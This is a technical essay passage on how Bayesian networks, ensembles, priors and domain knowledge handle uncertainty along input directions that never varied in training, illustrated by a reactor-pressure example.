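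A more direct test used principal components, which are perpendicular directions in input space ordered by how much the training images vary along them. In the directions with almost no variation, the sampled first-layer weights had almost exactly the prior's distribution, while the MAP weights were close to zero. The researchers then added noise to the test images along either the 50 components with the highest variance or the 50 with the lowest. The two methods performed about equally well with noise in the high-variance directions. Noise in the low-variance directions hardly affected the MAP network but made the Bayesian average perform much worse. This is the best evidence for their explanation, because only the direction of the noise differed between the two cases.

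Very small training sets also have many directions without variation. Fifty images with 784 pixels each leave at least 735 such directions, and most of these vary in new images. With 50 training images, the MAP network's accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits was 66.4% and the Bayesian network's was 53.4%. With 1,000 images, the accuracies were 90.2% and 90.3%.

### Neither response came from the data

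The MAP network does better on noisy digits because its assumption happens to be right for them. A speck in the corner has nothing to do with which digit someone wrote. People know this about handwriting, but the 60,000 images contain no evidence for it. Suppose the scanning software lit a corner pixel whenever someone fed in a page upside down, and no such page was in the training set. When that pixel was lit, a shape that looks like a 6 would be a 9. Training would still produce the same MAP network, which would read the shape as a 6 as confidently as if the pixel were black.

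The Bayesian average would be less confident, but its amount of uncertainty is no better justified. Izmailov and colleagues chose a prior variance of 0.01 by trying several values and keeping the one that worked best. The black pixels' weights got the same variance because all the weights shared one prior. If 50 black pixels change from 0 to 1, they add a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.7 to the input of every first-layer neuron. With a prior variance of 1, the standard deviation would be 7.

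Some researchers would answer that a Bayesian network is meant to flag such images, so its accuracy on them matters little. Izmailov and colleagues reply that a good representation of uncertainty should not amount to "I have little idea" when an image is still clearly recognizable. This is a fair standard for noisy digits, but applying it requires a person who can recognize the image, and nobody can tell the yield of a run at 8 bar by looking at its settings.

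### Priors that depend on the inputs

To make Bayesian networks more robust, Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior called EmpCov, short for empirical covariance. It gives the weights of each first-layer neuron the distribution

N(0, αΣ + εI),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the centred training inputs, α now sets the overall scale, and ε is a small positive number. Along each principal component, the prior variance is α times the variance of the data plus ε. In an unvaried direction only ε is left, so the sampled weights there are close to zero, as in the MAP network. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels, which makes it a legitimate prior in a model that predicts labels from inputs.

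EmpCov raised the Bayesian convolutional network's accuracy on noisy MNIST images from 32.7% to 58.3%. It also made the predicted probabilities on corrupted CIFAR-10 images more reliable. It hardly helped with fog or extra brightness, which shift the whole image's average value, and the researchers designed another prior for those. In a test where ten added pixels revealed the label during training but not afterwards, EmpCov lowered a fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%. Those pixels had varied a lot in the training images, so EmpCov allowed large weights on them.

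The gain on noisy images comes from assuming that whatever stayed constant in training has almost no effect. If EmpCov were applied to the centred pressure column in a linear surrogate, with ε = 0.0001, it would give the slope a standard deviation of 0.01 points of yield per bar. A move to 8 bar would then add only 0.03 points of uncertainty, so a lower confidence bound would give almost no warning. Betancourt's remedy for length scales also relied on the observed range of the inputs, but it erred in the opposite direction.

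To get more uncertainty away from the training data, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) argue in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* that the prior on the weights should depend on the new input as well as on the training inputs. They illustrate this with a logistic regression, a model for yes-or-no outcomes, in which one of two inputs was always 0.5 during training. Their prior contains the factor q(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability of "yes" at the new input. This factor favours weights that give unsure predictions.

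We can work out this example exactly. If the constant input changes by δ, the log-odds of "yes" become m + βδ, where the training data inform m but leave the slope β undetermined. Given m, the only factor that contains β is q(1 − q). As a function of the log-odds, this is the density of the standard logistic distribution, so converting the log-odds back into a probability makes every value of q between 0 and 1 equally likely. Neither the training labels nor the size of δ affects this result, so changing the input from 0.5 to 0.501 produces the same complete uncertainty about q as changing it from 0.5 to 100.

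In practice, Slavutsky and Blei approximate this posterior with a network trained on small resampled versions of the training set. An input that is constant in the original data is also constant in every resampled version, so the network is never trained on examples where it changes. Their main guarantee assumes that new inputs come from within the training support. In their tests on photographs, the method was more accurate than its rivals, but 10% of the training images were of the kind that dominated the test set, so the results are evidence about rare inputs more than about unvaried directions.

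### Infinitely wide networks

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is an approximation, so the behaviour of the sampled networks could in principle be an artefact of the sampling. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) avoids this problem by studying networks with infinitely wide layers. Each neuron sums contributions from the previous layer. If the weights are independent and their variance is inversely proportional to the width, this sum becomes Gaussian as the width grows. The network is then a Gaussian process, whose posterior has an exact formula for regression with Gaussian noise.

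The kernel of this process depends on the activation function. For d inputs, the first layer has the covariance

k₀(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x · x′)/d,

where σ_b² is the variance of the biases and σ_w² sets the variance of the weights. Later layers transform this according to the activation function. With two inputs, one hidden layer and both variances equal to 1, a ReLU network has a prior variance of 1.5 + r²/4 at a distance r from the origin. Its standard deviation is 1.2 at the origin and 5.1 at a distance of 10. A network with cosine activations has a standard deviation of about 1.2 at both places. In a third type, whose neurons respond only to inputs near their own centres, the standard deviation falls with distance until only the uncertainty in the output bias remains. Before any data arrive, the choice of activation function has already settled whether uncertainty rises, stays level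 or falls far from the origin.

The cosine network behaves much like the Gaussian process in the pressure example, with a length scale of √d/σ_w, where d is the number of inputs. MNIST has 784 inputs, so the length scale is 28 when σ_w = 1. Changing one always-black pixel from 0 to 1 then leaves a correlation of 0.999 between the old output and the new one, so the network's uncertainty barely increases.

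D'Angelo and Henning mapped the uncertainty of Bayesian neural networks fitted to small two-dimensional datasets. When the data lay on two concentric rings, a standard Gaussian process was uncertain in the empty centre and in the gap between the rings, but ReLU networks were not reliably uncertain there. Networks of ordinary width, sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, gave similar maps. Two priors on the weights that both fitted the data well led to very different uncertainty elsewhere.

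Their results on images are less clear-cut. They trained Gaussian processes to tell two MNIST digits apart and measured how often a picture of clothing got a higher uncertainty than a test digit. This happened 89% of the time with a length scale of 1 and 99% of the time with a length scale of 10, although accuracy on the digits was about 99.4% in both cases. The infinitely wide ReLU network reached 99.5% on the same uncertainty comparison, despite its poor maps in two dimensions. Clothing differs from digits in many pixels at once, so this test is easier than detecting a change in a single direction.

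### Predicting well or staying uncertain

Less flexible models can have a problem too. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, describe a model with only two hypotheses, g and h, which give different predictions for every input. Enough data from any small region show which one is right, and the epistemic uncertainty then disappears everywhere, even far from the data. In Young's example with the hidden bit, the two hypotheses agree throughout the training region, so the uncertainty outside it never shrinks. An engineer who allowed only two formulas for the yield could be in either position after 400 runs at 5 bar, depending on whether the formulas differ at that pressure.

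D'Angelo and Henning question in an appendix whether uncertainty that survives infinite data should be called epistemic, though they keep the word. They also argue that knowledge that improves a model's predictions can remove its uncertainty elsewhere. In their example, 35 noisy measurements follow a sine wave over two periods. A Gaussian process with a periodic kernel had about half the test error of one with the standard kernel (0.014 against 0.029). The measurements were also about 58 times as probable under the periodic kernel, judging by the average log probabilities. But uncertainty stayed low along the whole line with the periodic kernel, while it rose outside the measured range with the standard one. A function that followed the sine wave for two periods and then went flat would have produced the same measurements, so the data support periodicity only within the measured range, and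 the low uncertainty beyond it comes from the kernel.

Forcing a network to be uncertain can make it less accurate. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier in the ordinary way and again with outlier exposure, which adds unrelated images and trains the network to be unsure about them. Outlier exposure made the classifier better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar object, but lowered its accuracy on corrupted images of familiar objects by more than 10 percentage points. Li and colleagues conclude that designers must choose between generalizing to unfamiliar inputs and detecting them.

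They also found that epistemic uncertainty became a worse detector as the training set grew. A Bayesian final layer classified photographs of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks using features from an already trained network. With more photographs, the posterior narrowed and the layer behaved more like a MAP model. They generalize this to the limit of infinite data, where no uncertainty about the weights remains. That holds for weights on features that vary, but the weight on a feature that never varied would keep its prior however much data was added. More data would therefore not make detection in that direction better or worse.

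The two aims do not always conflict. Izmailov and colleagues point out that ensembles can do better than single networks at both detecting unfamiliar inputs and classifying corrupted ones. Andrew Gordon Wilson co-wrote both their paper and the 2025 study. But along a single direction that never varied in training, a model's reported uncertainty depends on an assumption about the effect of moving that way, and a small assumed effect means a small uncertainty. A designer can make a different assumption for each direction, such as almost no effect for a pixel at the edge of an image and a possibly large one for the pressure in a reactor. Someone who knows about images and reactors has to make this distinction, because in the training data the pixel and the pressure are both columns that never change.

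## Ensembles and the traces of random initialization

Drawing networks from the true posterior, as Izmailov and colleagues did, takes too long for most projects, so engineers usually train an ensemble instead. They might fit five networks to the same 400 runs, starting each from different random weights, and use the standard deviation of the five predictions as the uncertainty. The networks still disagree at 8 bar, even though nobody specified a prior. Because all five learned from the same records, the disagreement must come from the training procedure, and along an unvaried direction it comes from the random initial weights.

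### What gradient descent leaves alone

A linear model shows why. It predicts w·x for an input x, and its error on a training example is e = w·x − y. The gradient of ½e² with respect to the weights is e times x, a multiple of the input itself. Each step of gradient descent subtracts multiples of such gradients, so after any number of steps

w = w₀ + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ,

where w₀ is the random start and x₁, …, xₙ are the training inputs. The recorded yields affect only the numbers c. If the inputs are centred and v is an unvaried direction, then v·xᵢ = 0 for every example, and taking the product of both sides with v gives v·w = v·w₀. The weight in that direction ends training exactly where it began.

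If the engineer uses raw pressure readings, every gradient step moves the pressure weight w five times as far as the intercept b, because the input is always 5. Training changes both, but w − 5b keeps its starting value. In the earlier example with an 80% yield, an ensemble trained this way would have an average slope of 15.4 points per bar, the same false slope as the Bayesian regression.

The first layer of a neural network behaves the same way. By the chain rule, the gradient for a first-layer neuron's weights is the input x times a single number, which depends on the label and the rest of the network. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) give this proof for networks with one hidden layer in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. Advani and Saxe (2017) had already named the effect the "frozen subspace" in linear models, in *High-dimensional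 dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*. The effect does not depend on step size. In *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) note that directions outside the span of the training data stay frozen even when the steps are large enough to make the loss oscillate.

Many engineers train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight separately. The weight of an always-zero column has a gradient of zero, so Adam doesn't change it either. But if two inputs, such as temperature and pressure, always rose together, the rescaling can shift the weights along the combination that never varied, even though the runs contain no evidence about it.

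### A formula for the disagreement

Young uses the frozen weights to calculate exactly how much an ensemble of linear models disagrees. The data have more inputs than examples and no noise, and each member trains until it fits them perfectly. The starting weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation α. Each member then ends at

w = Pw₀ + w_fit.

Here P keeps the part of a vector that lies in unvaried directions and removes the rest, and w_fit is the shortest weight vector that fits the data. All members share w_fit, so they differ only in Pw₀. The variance of their predictions at a new input x is

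α²‖Px‖²,

where ‖Px‖ is the length of the unvaried part of x.

A Bayesian who gives each true weight a prior standard deviation of τ gets a variance of τ²‖Px‖² for the same input. The ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times this, so it is correct only if α happens to equal τ. People choose α to make training run smoothly, not to express a belief about the true weights, as τ does.

Young tested the formula with 60 inputs and 20 examples, which leaves 40 unvaried directions. The ensembles had 256 members, τ was 1, and α took 11 values from 0.03 to 10. The measured variances matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%, about the sampling error expected from averaging ten repeats. The ensemble's variance grew by a factor of 100,000 from the smallest α to the largest, while the correct variance stayed constant. The two were equal at α = 1.

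The formula also applies to the plant, where runs far outnumber inputs, because pressure still never varied. A standard initialization gives each weight a variance of one over the number of inputs. With four centred inputs, α is 0.5, and moving from 5 to 8 bar adds a standard deviation of 1.5 points of yield. If the engineer adds twelve more columns, such as the outdoor temperature, α falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation at 8 bar halves, although she has learned nothing about pressure. If she keeps the four inputs but records pressure in tenths of a bar, the move is 30 units and the standard deviation is 15 points. The standard deviation of the slope is 0.5 points per bar with the original units and 5 with the new ones. The priors of the two engineers in the first example differed by the same amounts, but here the difference comes from the units. Engineers usually remove the effect of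 units by dividing each column by its standard deviation, which is impossible for pressure because its standard deviation is zero.

A real ensemble adds sampling error. With five members, the measured standard deviation has a one-in-twenty chance of being less than 42% of the formula's value.

In the formula, ‖Px‖ is zero within the training data and grows as inputs move away from them in unvaried directions. An ensemble can therefore rank inputs correctly by how far they lie in those directions and still be wrong about how much the outcome might change. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of a learned model of a robot's motion, found that even independently seeded members were 5.2 times overconfident at a horizon of 100 steps. Their intervals contained the true value 15% of the time, compared with 68% for a calibrated Gaussian. That error has many sources besides unvaried directions.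 The best correction in the study was to multiply the reported spread by a separate factor for each horizon, but this requires measured outcomes, and the plant has none at 8 bar.

### Networks with a hidden layer

In a nonlinear network, the frozen weights can switch neurons on and off as well as add a random slope. Melamed and colleagues study a network with d inputs and m hidden ReLU neurons that sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of its output. The training data have no component in ℓ of the d dimensions. Training changes only the first layer, and the output weights are fixed at ±1/√m.

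At any point within the data subspace, they measure how steeply the output changes as the input leaves that subspace. If k hidden neurons are active there and the weights have the standard starting variance of 1/d, then with high probability the length of this gradient lies between

√(kℓ/(2md)) and √(2kℓ/(md)).

Neither bound depends on the number of examples or on their labels. For inputs with 784 entries that vary in only 28 dimensions, with half the neurons active, the bounds are 0.49 and 0.98. If the slope stayed constant, a move of length 5 would change the output by about 2 to 5 units. This is a fairly small move, since an input whose 784 entries all have size one has length 28.

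Melamed and colleagues construct a small move that flips the label, because a steep slope at one point does not prove that such a move exists. They add up the frozen weights of all neurons with negative output weights and subtract those of all neurons with positive ones. Moving the network's input in the resulting direction raises the input to every neuron in the first group and lowers it for every neuron in the second, so the output falls until its sign changes. The same direction works for every input that the network labels positive, and the opposite direction works for those it labels negative, though the distance needed depends on the input.

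The theorem applies only when there are far more unvaried dimensions than neurons. With 784 input dimensions, 756 of them unvaried, its condition allows at most three hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a limitation of their proof technique, and their experiments support this view. When they trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on seven points along a line in the plane, its decision boundary passed close to the points, on either side of the line. A five-layer network gave a similar result.

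They also trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions, and searched for the smallest change that would flip each of 200 labels. When they shrank the first layer's initial weights, changes outside the 32 dimensions had to be much larger to flip a label, while changes within them worked almost as well as before. This is strong evidence that the slopes outside the data come from the initialization, since the training examples were the same.

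Each member of an ensemble has its own frozen weights, which leave slopes that an optimizer can exploit. The members' predictions differ outside the data subspace, but by an amount that depends on the scale of the initial weights. According to the theory, if their standard deviation is 1/(d√2) instead of 1/√d, the gradient is below 1/√d, which is 0.036 for d = 784 inputs.

Melamed and colleagues present smaller initial weights as a way to make classifiers more robust. Smaller weights suit digit images, where always-black pixels should have little effect on the prediction. But if pressure never varied in the training data, smaller weights make all five networks predict almost the same output whatever the pressure.

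Advani and Saxe found that low test error also requires small initial weights when there are fewer examples than inputs. Test examples then vary in directions that the training examples did not, and the random weights left over in those directions add noise to the predictions. *Minnorm training* (2018) describes a training method that drives the frozen weights toward zero and eventually matches a linear model from which the researchers had removed those weights by hand. An engineer who tunes α for accuracy therefore has a reason to make it small, which also reduces the reported uncertainty about pressure.

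### Weight decay

Most training recipes shrink the frozen weights anyway. *Weight decay* adds a penalty of ½λ‖w‖² to the loss, and the gradient of that penalty is λw. With a step size of η, each step of gradient descent then multiplies a frozen weight by 1 − ηλ, because the data contribute nothing to its gradient. After T steps, the weight is

(1 − ηλ)^T

times its starting value. Melamed and colleagues prove that the upper bound on the gradient outside the data subspace shrinks by the same factor.

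Suppose ηλ = 0.00005, as it is when the step size η is 0.001 and λ is 0.05. The table follows the ensemble with pressure recorded in tenths of a bar. That ensemble's standard deviation at 8 bar started at 15 points.

| Training steps | Share of the starting weight left | Standard deviation at 8 bar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 15 points |
| 10,000 | 61% | 9.1 points |
| 50,000 | 8.2% | 1.2 points |
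| 100,000 | 0.7% | 0.1 points |

After 100,000 steps the disagreement has nearly vanished, although the engineer has gained no evidence about pressure. With κ = 2, the penalty in the lower confidence bound has fallen from 30 points to 0.2, and stopping earlier could have given her almost any value in between. The weights for temperature and feed rate do not vanish, because the data pull them back toward the values that fit the runs.

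Weight decay trains each ensemble member toward the MAP network, in which the weight for an unvaried direction is zero. The members therefore all end up at the centre of the prior in that direction, with no spread between them, whereas the posterior would keep the prior's full width.

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando argue in *Position* that ensemble disagreement can reflect only differences among the hypotheses its members represent, and that the members can all extrapolate confidently and be wrong together. They also point out that, for classifiers, the usual measure of disagreement among M members cannot exceed log M, or 1.6 nats for five members. This limit hardly matters for an ensemble after long weight decay, because every member represents the same hypothesis, that pressure has no effect.

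### Models trained across many tasks

The formula with α applies when many weight vectors fit the training data equally well. Young also covers the opposite case, in which training has a single best solution and every member finds it. This happens with models that learn from a long series of tasks. A *prior-data fitted network*, for example, trains on a huge number of synthetic datasets. It then takes an entire new dataset as input and predicts the missing outcomes without further training.

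In the earlier example with the hidden bit J, the labels at X = 0 carry no information about the label at X = 1. Each value of J would be one task. Over many tasks, the forecast for X = 1 with the lowest average loss is 50%, because J is 1 half the time. Every well-trained member of the ensemble therefore forecasts 50%. Young proves that any reasonable measure of the members' disagreement goes to zero as training continues, while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same.

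Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on the noisy version, in which the label at X = 1 matches J 90% of the time and the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats. Each network received 12 uninformative labels per task. The networks' disagreement was 0.231 nats after 10 training steps and 0.00035 nats after 30,000. The early figure reflected the random starting weights, so it was no more meaningful than the late one.

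The forecast of 50% is still correct, but the ensemble no longer shows why. In a faithful sample from the posterior, half the members would forecast 10% and the other half 90%, so the user could see that one measurement at X = 1 could largely settle which forecast is right. When all eight members forecast 50%, the outcome looks like a coin flip, and a user who accepts that has no reason to measure anything.

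Disagreement between real networks of this kind does not vanish so completely. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, trained several copies independently on synthetic tables and compared their predictions on real ones. Disagreement fell quickly at first, then levelled off after about 10,000 training datasets. Beyond that, the share of cases in which two copies predicted different classes fell only from 9.1% to 7.6% for one architecture and from 6.7% to 3.7% for another.

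Hülskamp and colleagues suggest that the remaining disagreement occurs mostly on inputs that are rare in the synthetic data and so contribute little to the training loss. They expect it to grow on datasets unlike any the synthetic prior can generate, and report that it does. This disagreement does not reveal errors that all the copies share. If the plant's engineer gave such a network her 400 runs, its forecast at 8 bar would depend on how inputs affected outcomes in the synthetic tables. Several copies could agree closely on that forecast, but their agreement would show only that they had learned the same prior.

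### How the members came to differ

Most ensembles used in practice fall between Young's two cases, and how much their members disagree depends on how they were trained. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured this for small language models. To save computation, developers sometimes train one model partway, then continue training several copies with the data in different orders. Branching halfway through training lost about 63% of the spread between fully independent models. By extrapolation, branching with a tenth of the training left would lose about 82%. When the branches trained only small add-on matrices (LoRA, a common way to save computing resources), the spread was two to four times smaller still.

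These models were predicting ordinary text, so the numbers measure disagreement in general rather than along unvaried directions. Copies branched from a common parent would not disagree at all in a frozen weight, whenever they branched, because they all inherit its starting value and neither the order of the data nor further training changes it.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also compared independent models that differed only in their starting weights with models that saw the data in different orders as well. The second group had only about 4% more spread on average. *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators* (2026) likewise found that in surrogates for physical simulations, initialization often accounts for the largest share of the variance between models, though the share depends on the architecture. It warns that ensembles that vary only the initialization can miss the uncertainty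 from having one particular training set.

The usual remedy for that omission is the *bootstrap*, which gives each member its own random resample of the records. This helps with temperature and feed rate, because different resamples give somewhat different slopes. But all 400 runs have a pressure of 5 bar, so resampling them adds nothing to the frozen part of the disagreement.

### Choosing the spread on purpose

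If the disagreement comes from random numbers, the engineer can at least choose their distribution. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) propose a simple way to do this in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted agents that learn by trial and error to explore places that might hold a reward. If an agent has never received a reward, all the members of a bootstrapped ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, which leaves the agent with no incentive to go anywhere new.

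Their remedy gives each member a second network with fixed random weights. The member's prediction is the sum of the two networks' outputs, and training adjusts the first network so that this sum fits the data. Where there are data, the first network learns to cancel the fixed network's contribution. Elsewhere, nothing forces it to, so the members' predictions differ by roughly as much as their fixed networks do.

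In a linear model with Gaussian noise, the method gives exact samples from the posterior. Each member draws a weight vector from the prior and keeps it fixed. It adds fresh random noise to the recorded yields, with the same variance σ² as the real noise. Then it fits a second weight vector to what the first leaves unexplained, with a penalty of σ²/τ² on the second vector's squared length. Because pressure never varied in the data, the second vector's pressure component doesn't affect the fit, and the penalty sets it to zero. Each member therefore keeps the pressure slope it drew from the prior, and across the ensemble these slopes have a standard deviation of τ. Along the directions that did vary, the noise added to the yields creates the right amount of disagreement, whereas members of an ordinary ensemble would all converge to the same fit.

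Osband and colleagues explain that initial weights ordinarily serve as both the starting point for training and a kind of prior. Their method separates these roles, so weight decay can remove the leftover starting weights without changing the intended spread. But their general algorithm for neural networks doesn't include weight decay. In a linear model trained that way, the leftover weights would remain and the variance of the slope would be τ² + α².

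The method worked well in their tests. In one, an agent in a grid earned a reward only if it moved right at all N steps, with a small penalty for each move right. Random exploration needs about 2^N attempts to find the reward. With prior functions, the learning time grew roughly as N³, and the method worked on much larger grids than ordinary bootstrapped ensembles did. Pulling each member's weights toward their own random starting values is equally exact in the linear case, but it gave little or no benefit. Osband and colleagues suspect that in large networks a penalty on the weights does little to control the outputs.

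These tests reward a large spread more than an accurate one. An exploring agent that overestimates its uncertainty visits a place, finds nothing and updates its predictions, but an engineer searching old records can't correct the error that way. Performance also depended on the scale the researchers chose for the fixed networks, both on the grid and in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. They leave open which prior functions are suitable.

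For the plant, the engineer would have to choose a standard deviation for the slope of pressure, as the two engineers in the first example did, and she cannot test her choice with the 400 runs. The advantage over ordinary training is that she knows the number, she can ask a chemist whether it is sensible, and it won't change if a colleague adds a column or trains for another 50,000 steps.

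## Assumptions that carry evidence into an unvaried direction

The chemist's opinion may be useful even if nobody has ever run this plant at 8 bar. People often correctly predict the effect of changing something that never varied in their own data. For example, a student who times pendulums of different lengths in one laboratory never varies gravity, but can still work out that a one-metre pendulum, which takes 2.0 seconds for a full swing on Earth, would take 4.9 seconds on the Moon.

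Such predictions work because people assume that different cases share some structure, which they often learn from data. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) discuss an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that each bag holds a single colour, though the colour differs between bags. After drawing one black marble from a new bag, they can infer that the rest are probably black too. They are relying on a belief about bags in general that they formed from the earlier bags, which Goodman called an overhypothesis.

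Statisticians build the same idea into *hierarchical models*, in which several unknown quantities share a prior whose settings are also unknown. Gelman (2006) counts it as a theoretical advantage that these models estimate the prior's settings from data rather than relying on subjective judgment. This is a serious objection to the argument so far, because if the engineer can estimate the size of a typical slope from the plant's other inputs, the engineer may not need to choose a standard deviation for pressure.

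### A scale learned from nine other inputs

Suppose the plant has ten inputs and the operators varied all of them except pressure. To make the slopes comparable, the engineer measures each one as the points of yield gained by moving that input across the whole range the equipment allows. For pressure that range is 1 to 10 bar, so a move from 5 to 8 bar covers a third of it. She assumes that all ten slopes come from one normal distribution,

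wᵢ ~ N(0, τ²), for i = 1, …, 10,

and that τ is unknown. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), an overview of Bayesian statistics, describes models of this kind, in which each estimate moves toward the mean of the group. Here the runs are plentiful enough to show the nine varied slopes almost exactly.

The engineer also needs a prior for τ². She chooses an inverse gamma distribution with a density proportional to (τ²)^(−2.5) exp(−50/τ²), which gives every slope a standard deviation of 10 before any data. Multiplying this density by the probability of the nine slopes gives another inverse gamma distribution. Its mean is the posterior variance of the pressure slope:

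Var(w₁₀ | runs) = (100 + w₁² + … + w₉²) / 10.

This is the average of ten numbers: the prior variance of 100 and the nine squared slopes. If the nine slopes are 1, −2, 0.5, 3, −1, 2, −0.5, 1.5 and −2.5, their squares add up to 28, and the standard deviation for pressure falls from 10 to 3.6. If each slope were ten times as large, the standard deviation would instead rise to 17. At 8 bar, the standard deviation due to the pressure slope would be 1.2 points with the smaller slopes and 5.7 with the larger ones.

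So the uncertainty about the pressure slope does depend on data in which pressure never changed, because the runs change beliefs about τ and the prior links τ to that slope. Florens and Simoni describe the same route by which data can inform a non-identified parameter. This route gives information only about the typical size of a slope, and the estimate of the pressure slope is still zero. Even if the plant had 1,000 varied inputs with a typical slope of 2, the standard deviation for the pressure slope would settle near 2.

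### When the tenth input is unlike the others

In a second model, the nine varied slopes have the same distribution as before, but the pressure slope has a standard deviation of 10τ. Since pressure never changed, its slope has no effect on any run, and any given set of runs is equally probable under both models. The runs therefore don't change the odds the engineer assigned to the two models. The table shows the standard deviation of the pressure slope for different probabilities that the second model is correct.

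| Probability that pressure is special | Small slopes for the other nine | Slopes ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6 | 17 |
| 1% | 5.0 | 24 |
| 10% | 11.8 | 56 |
| 100% | 36 | 170 |

The runs determine which column applies but give no information about which row does. When the slopes are small, a 10% chance that pressure is special is enough to make the standard deviation larger than it was before the first run.

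Inputs that never varied are also unlikely to resemble the rest, because the reason an input stayed constant is related to the size of its effect. Operators hold some inputs constant because small changes in them do damage, and others because nobody thinks they matter.

Statisticians call the assumption that pressure is like the other inputs *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the inputs' labels would not change the prior. In 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne questioned such priors for schools, because records showed that schools differ widely. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling a thanksgiving themed post* (2022), on Andrew Gelman's blog, replies that exchangeable does not mean identical. That is a good answer for schools, because each school's own results can pull its estimate away from the group. But pressure never varied in the training data, so if it is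 unlike the other inputs, the data contain nothing that could correct the assumption.

*Modelos Jerarquicos*, a set of course notes, uses the divorce rates of eight American states to show how a label can matter. A statistician with no information to tell the states apart should treat their rates as exchangeable, but should stop doing so after learning that one of them is Nevada, where the rate was known to be unusually high. *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications* (Bernardo, 1996) describes partial exchangeability, which allows for setups that are related but not alike. The engineer could use it to group pressure with only the inputs that affect the gas, but the runs would not help her choose that group.

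Young compared the earlier Gaussian-process example, in which two hypotheses differ only outside the training interval, with one in which they give the function a variance of 1 or 4 everywhere. In the second case, the uncertainty at x = 8 from not knowing the true hypothesis fell by 0.036 nats as the number of training examples rose from 2 to 24, and all ten repeats of a statistical test detected the fall. None of the ten repeats detected a fall in the earlier example. Learning which hypothesis is true also reduces uncertainty at a new input only if the hypotheses make different predictions there. Two hypotheses that differed only in length scale made the same prediction at x = 8, so telling them apart did not change the prediction.

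Young's test needs a known prior, and Young supplied one in each experiment. An engineer who applied the test to her hierarchical model would see the uncertainty fall. This result would only confirm that the model assumes a common scale, though she might mistake it for support for the model.

### Symmetry, physical laws and causes

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) lists new data, recalibration and explicit domain knowledge as the usual remedies for using a model outside its training domain. Recalibration needs outcomes from the new domain, so an engineer with only old records is left with domain knowledge.

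One form of it is symmetry. Suppose the reactor has two identical feed nozzles, A and B, and swapping their flows makes no difference to the yield:

f(a, b) = f(b, a).

The operators varied the flow through A and kept B at 4 litres per minute. Their runs measure f(a, 4), and by the assumed symmetry, each run also gives a value of f(4, b). This gives the surrogate evidence about changing B while A stays at 4, but not about setting both nozzles to 6. If B is partly blocked, the symmetry is false, but the operators could not detect this from their runs, because any yields measured with B at 4 are compatible with a symmetric function.

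Physical laws can carry evidence further. If the period T of a pendulum making small swings depends only on its length L, its mass and the strength of gravity g, then the units leave one possibility:

T = c·√(L/g).

Timing pendulums of several lengths gives c, which then determines the effect of gravity. The student's records could also have refuted part of this reasoning by showing that the period does not grow as the square root of the length.

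Measurements in one laboratory could not fully test the assumption that a pendulum's period T depends only on its length L and the gravitational acceleration g. If the period also depended on another fixed acceleration, a₀, the true law could be T = √(L/g)·h(g/a₀) for some function h. In one laboratory g/a₀ never changes, so the period would still grow as the square root of the length, but a prediction for the Moon that left out h could be badly wrong. Ruling this out required measurements in places where gravity differs. In the 1670s the astronomer Jean Richer found that a pendulum clock regulated in Paris lost about two and a half minutes a day in Cayenne, near the equator, where gravity is slightly weaker.

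The useful law for the plant is the earlier one, that total pressure matters only through the reactants' partial pressures. If the operators varied the inert gas from 20% to 60% of the feed at 5 bar, the reactants' combined partial pressure ranged from 4 bar down to 2. Under that law, these runs are also informative about 8 bar with 50% to 75% inert gas. But an optimizer may propose 8 bar with the inert gas still at 20%, which would put the reactants at 6.4 bar, higher than in any run. The law reduces a question about total pressure, which never varied, to ordinary extrapolation in the reactants' partial pressure, which did.

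This law can also fail. In some gas reactions, a molecule breaks apart only after colliding with another molecule, which can be inert. The yield would then also depend on total pressure, and runs at a constant 5 bar could not test for that dependence.

Knowledge of causes can also provide evidence about a direction the data never varied. Suppose pressure affects the yield only by changing how much of the catalyst's surface the reactants cover, and the plant records this coverage. In the runs, yield rises by 0.6 ± 0.1 points for each percentage point of coverage. A laboratory has found that each bar of pressure adds 2 ± 0.5 percentage points of coverage. Multiplying the two gives a slope of 1.2 points of yield per bar, with a standard deviation of about 0.36. But if pressure also speeds up an unwanted side reaction, the true slope could be negative, and the 0.36 does not account for that possibility.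 The calculation also assumes that coverage causes the change in yield, and Box warned that happenstance data may not show this.

### Pretraining on tasks in which the input did vary

Records from sister plants can also provide evidence. Suppose many of these plants varied the pressure, and their slopes averaged 2 points per bar with a standard deviation of 0.5 between plants. The first engineer in the opening example would have had good reason to give the slope a standard deviation of 0.5. A standard deviation of 5 between plants would have supported the second engineer.

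A model pretrained on the sister plants' records could learn this distribution without anyone writing it down. *Meta-learning*, which trains a model on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one, can do the same. Pressure was then constant in the 400 runs used to adapt the model, but it varied across the training data as a whole. Both approaches still rely on the assumption that this plant responds to pressure as the others do.

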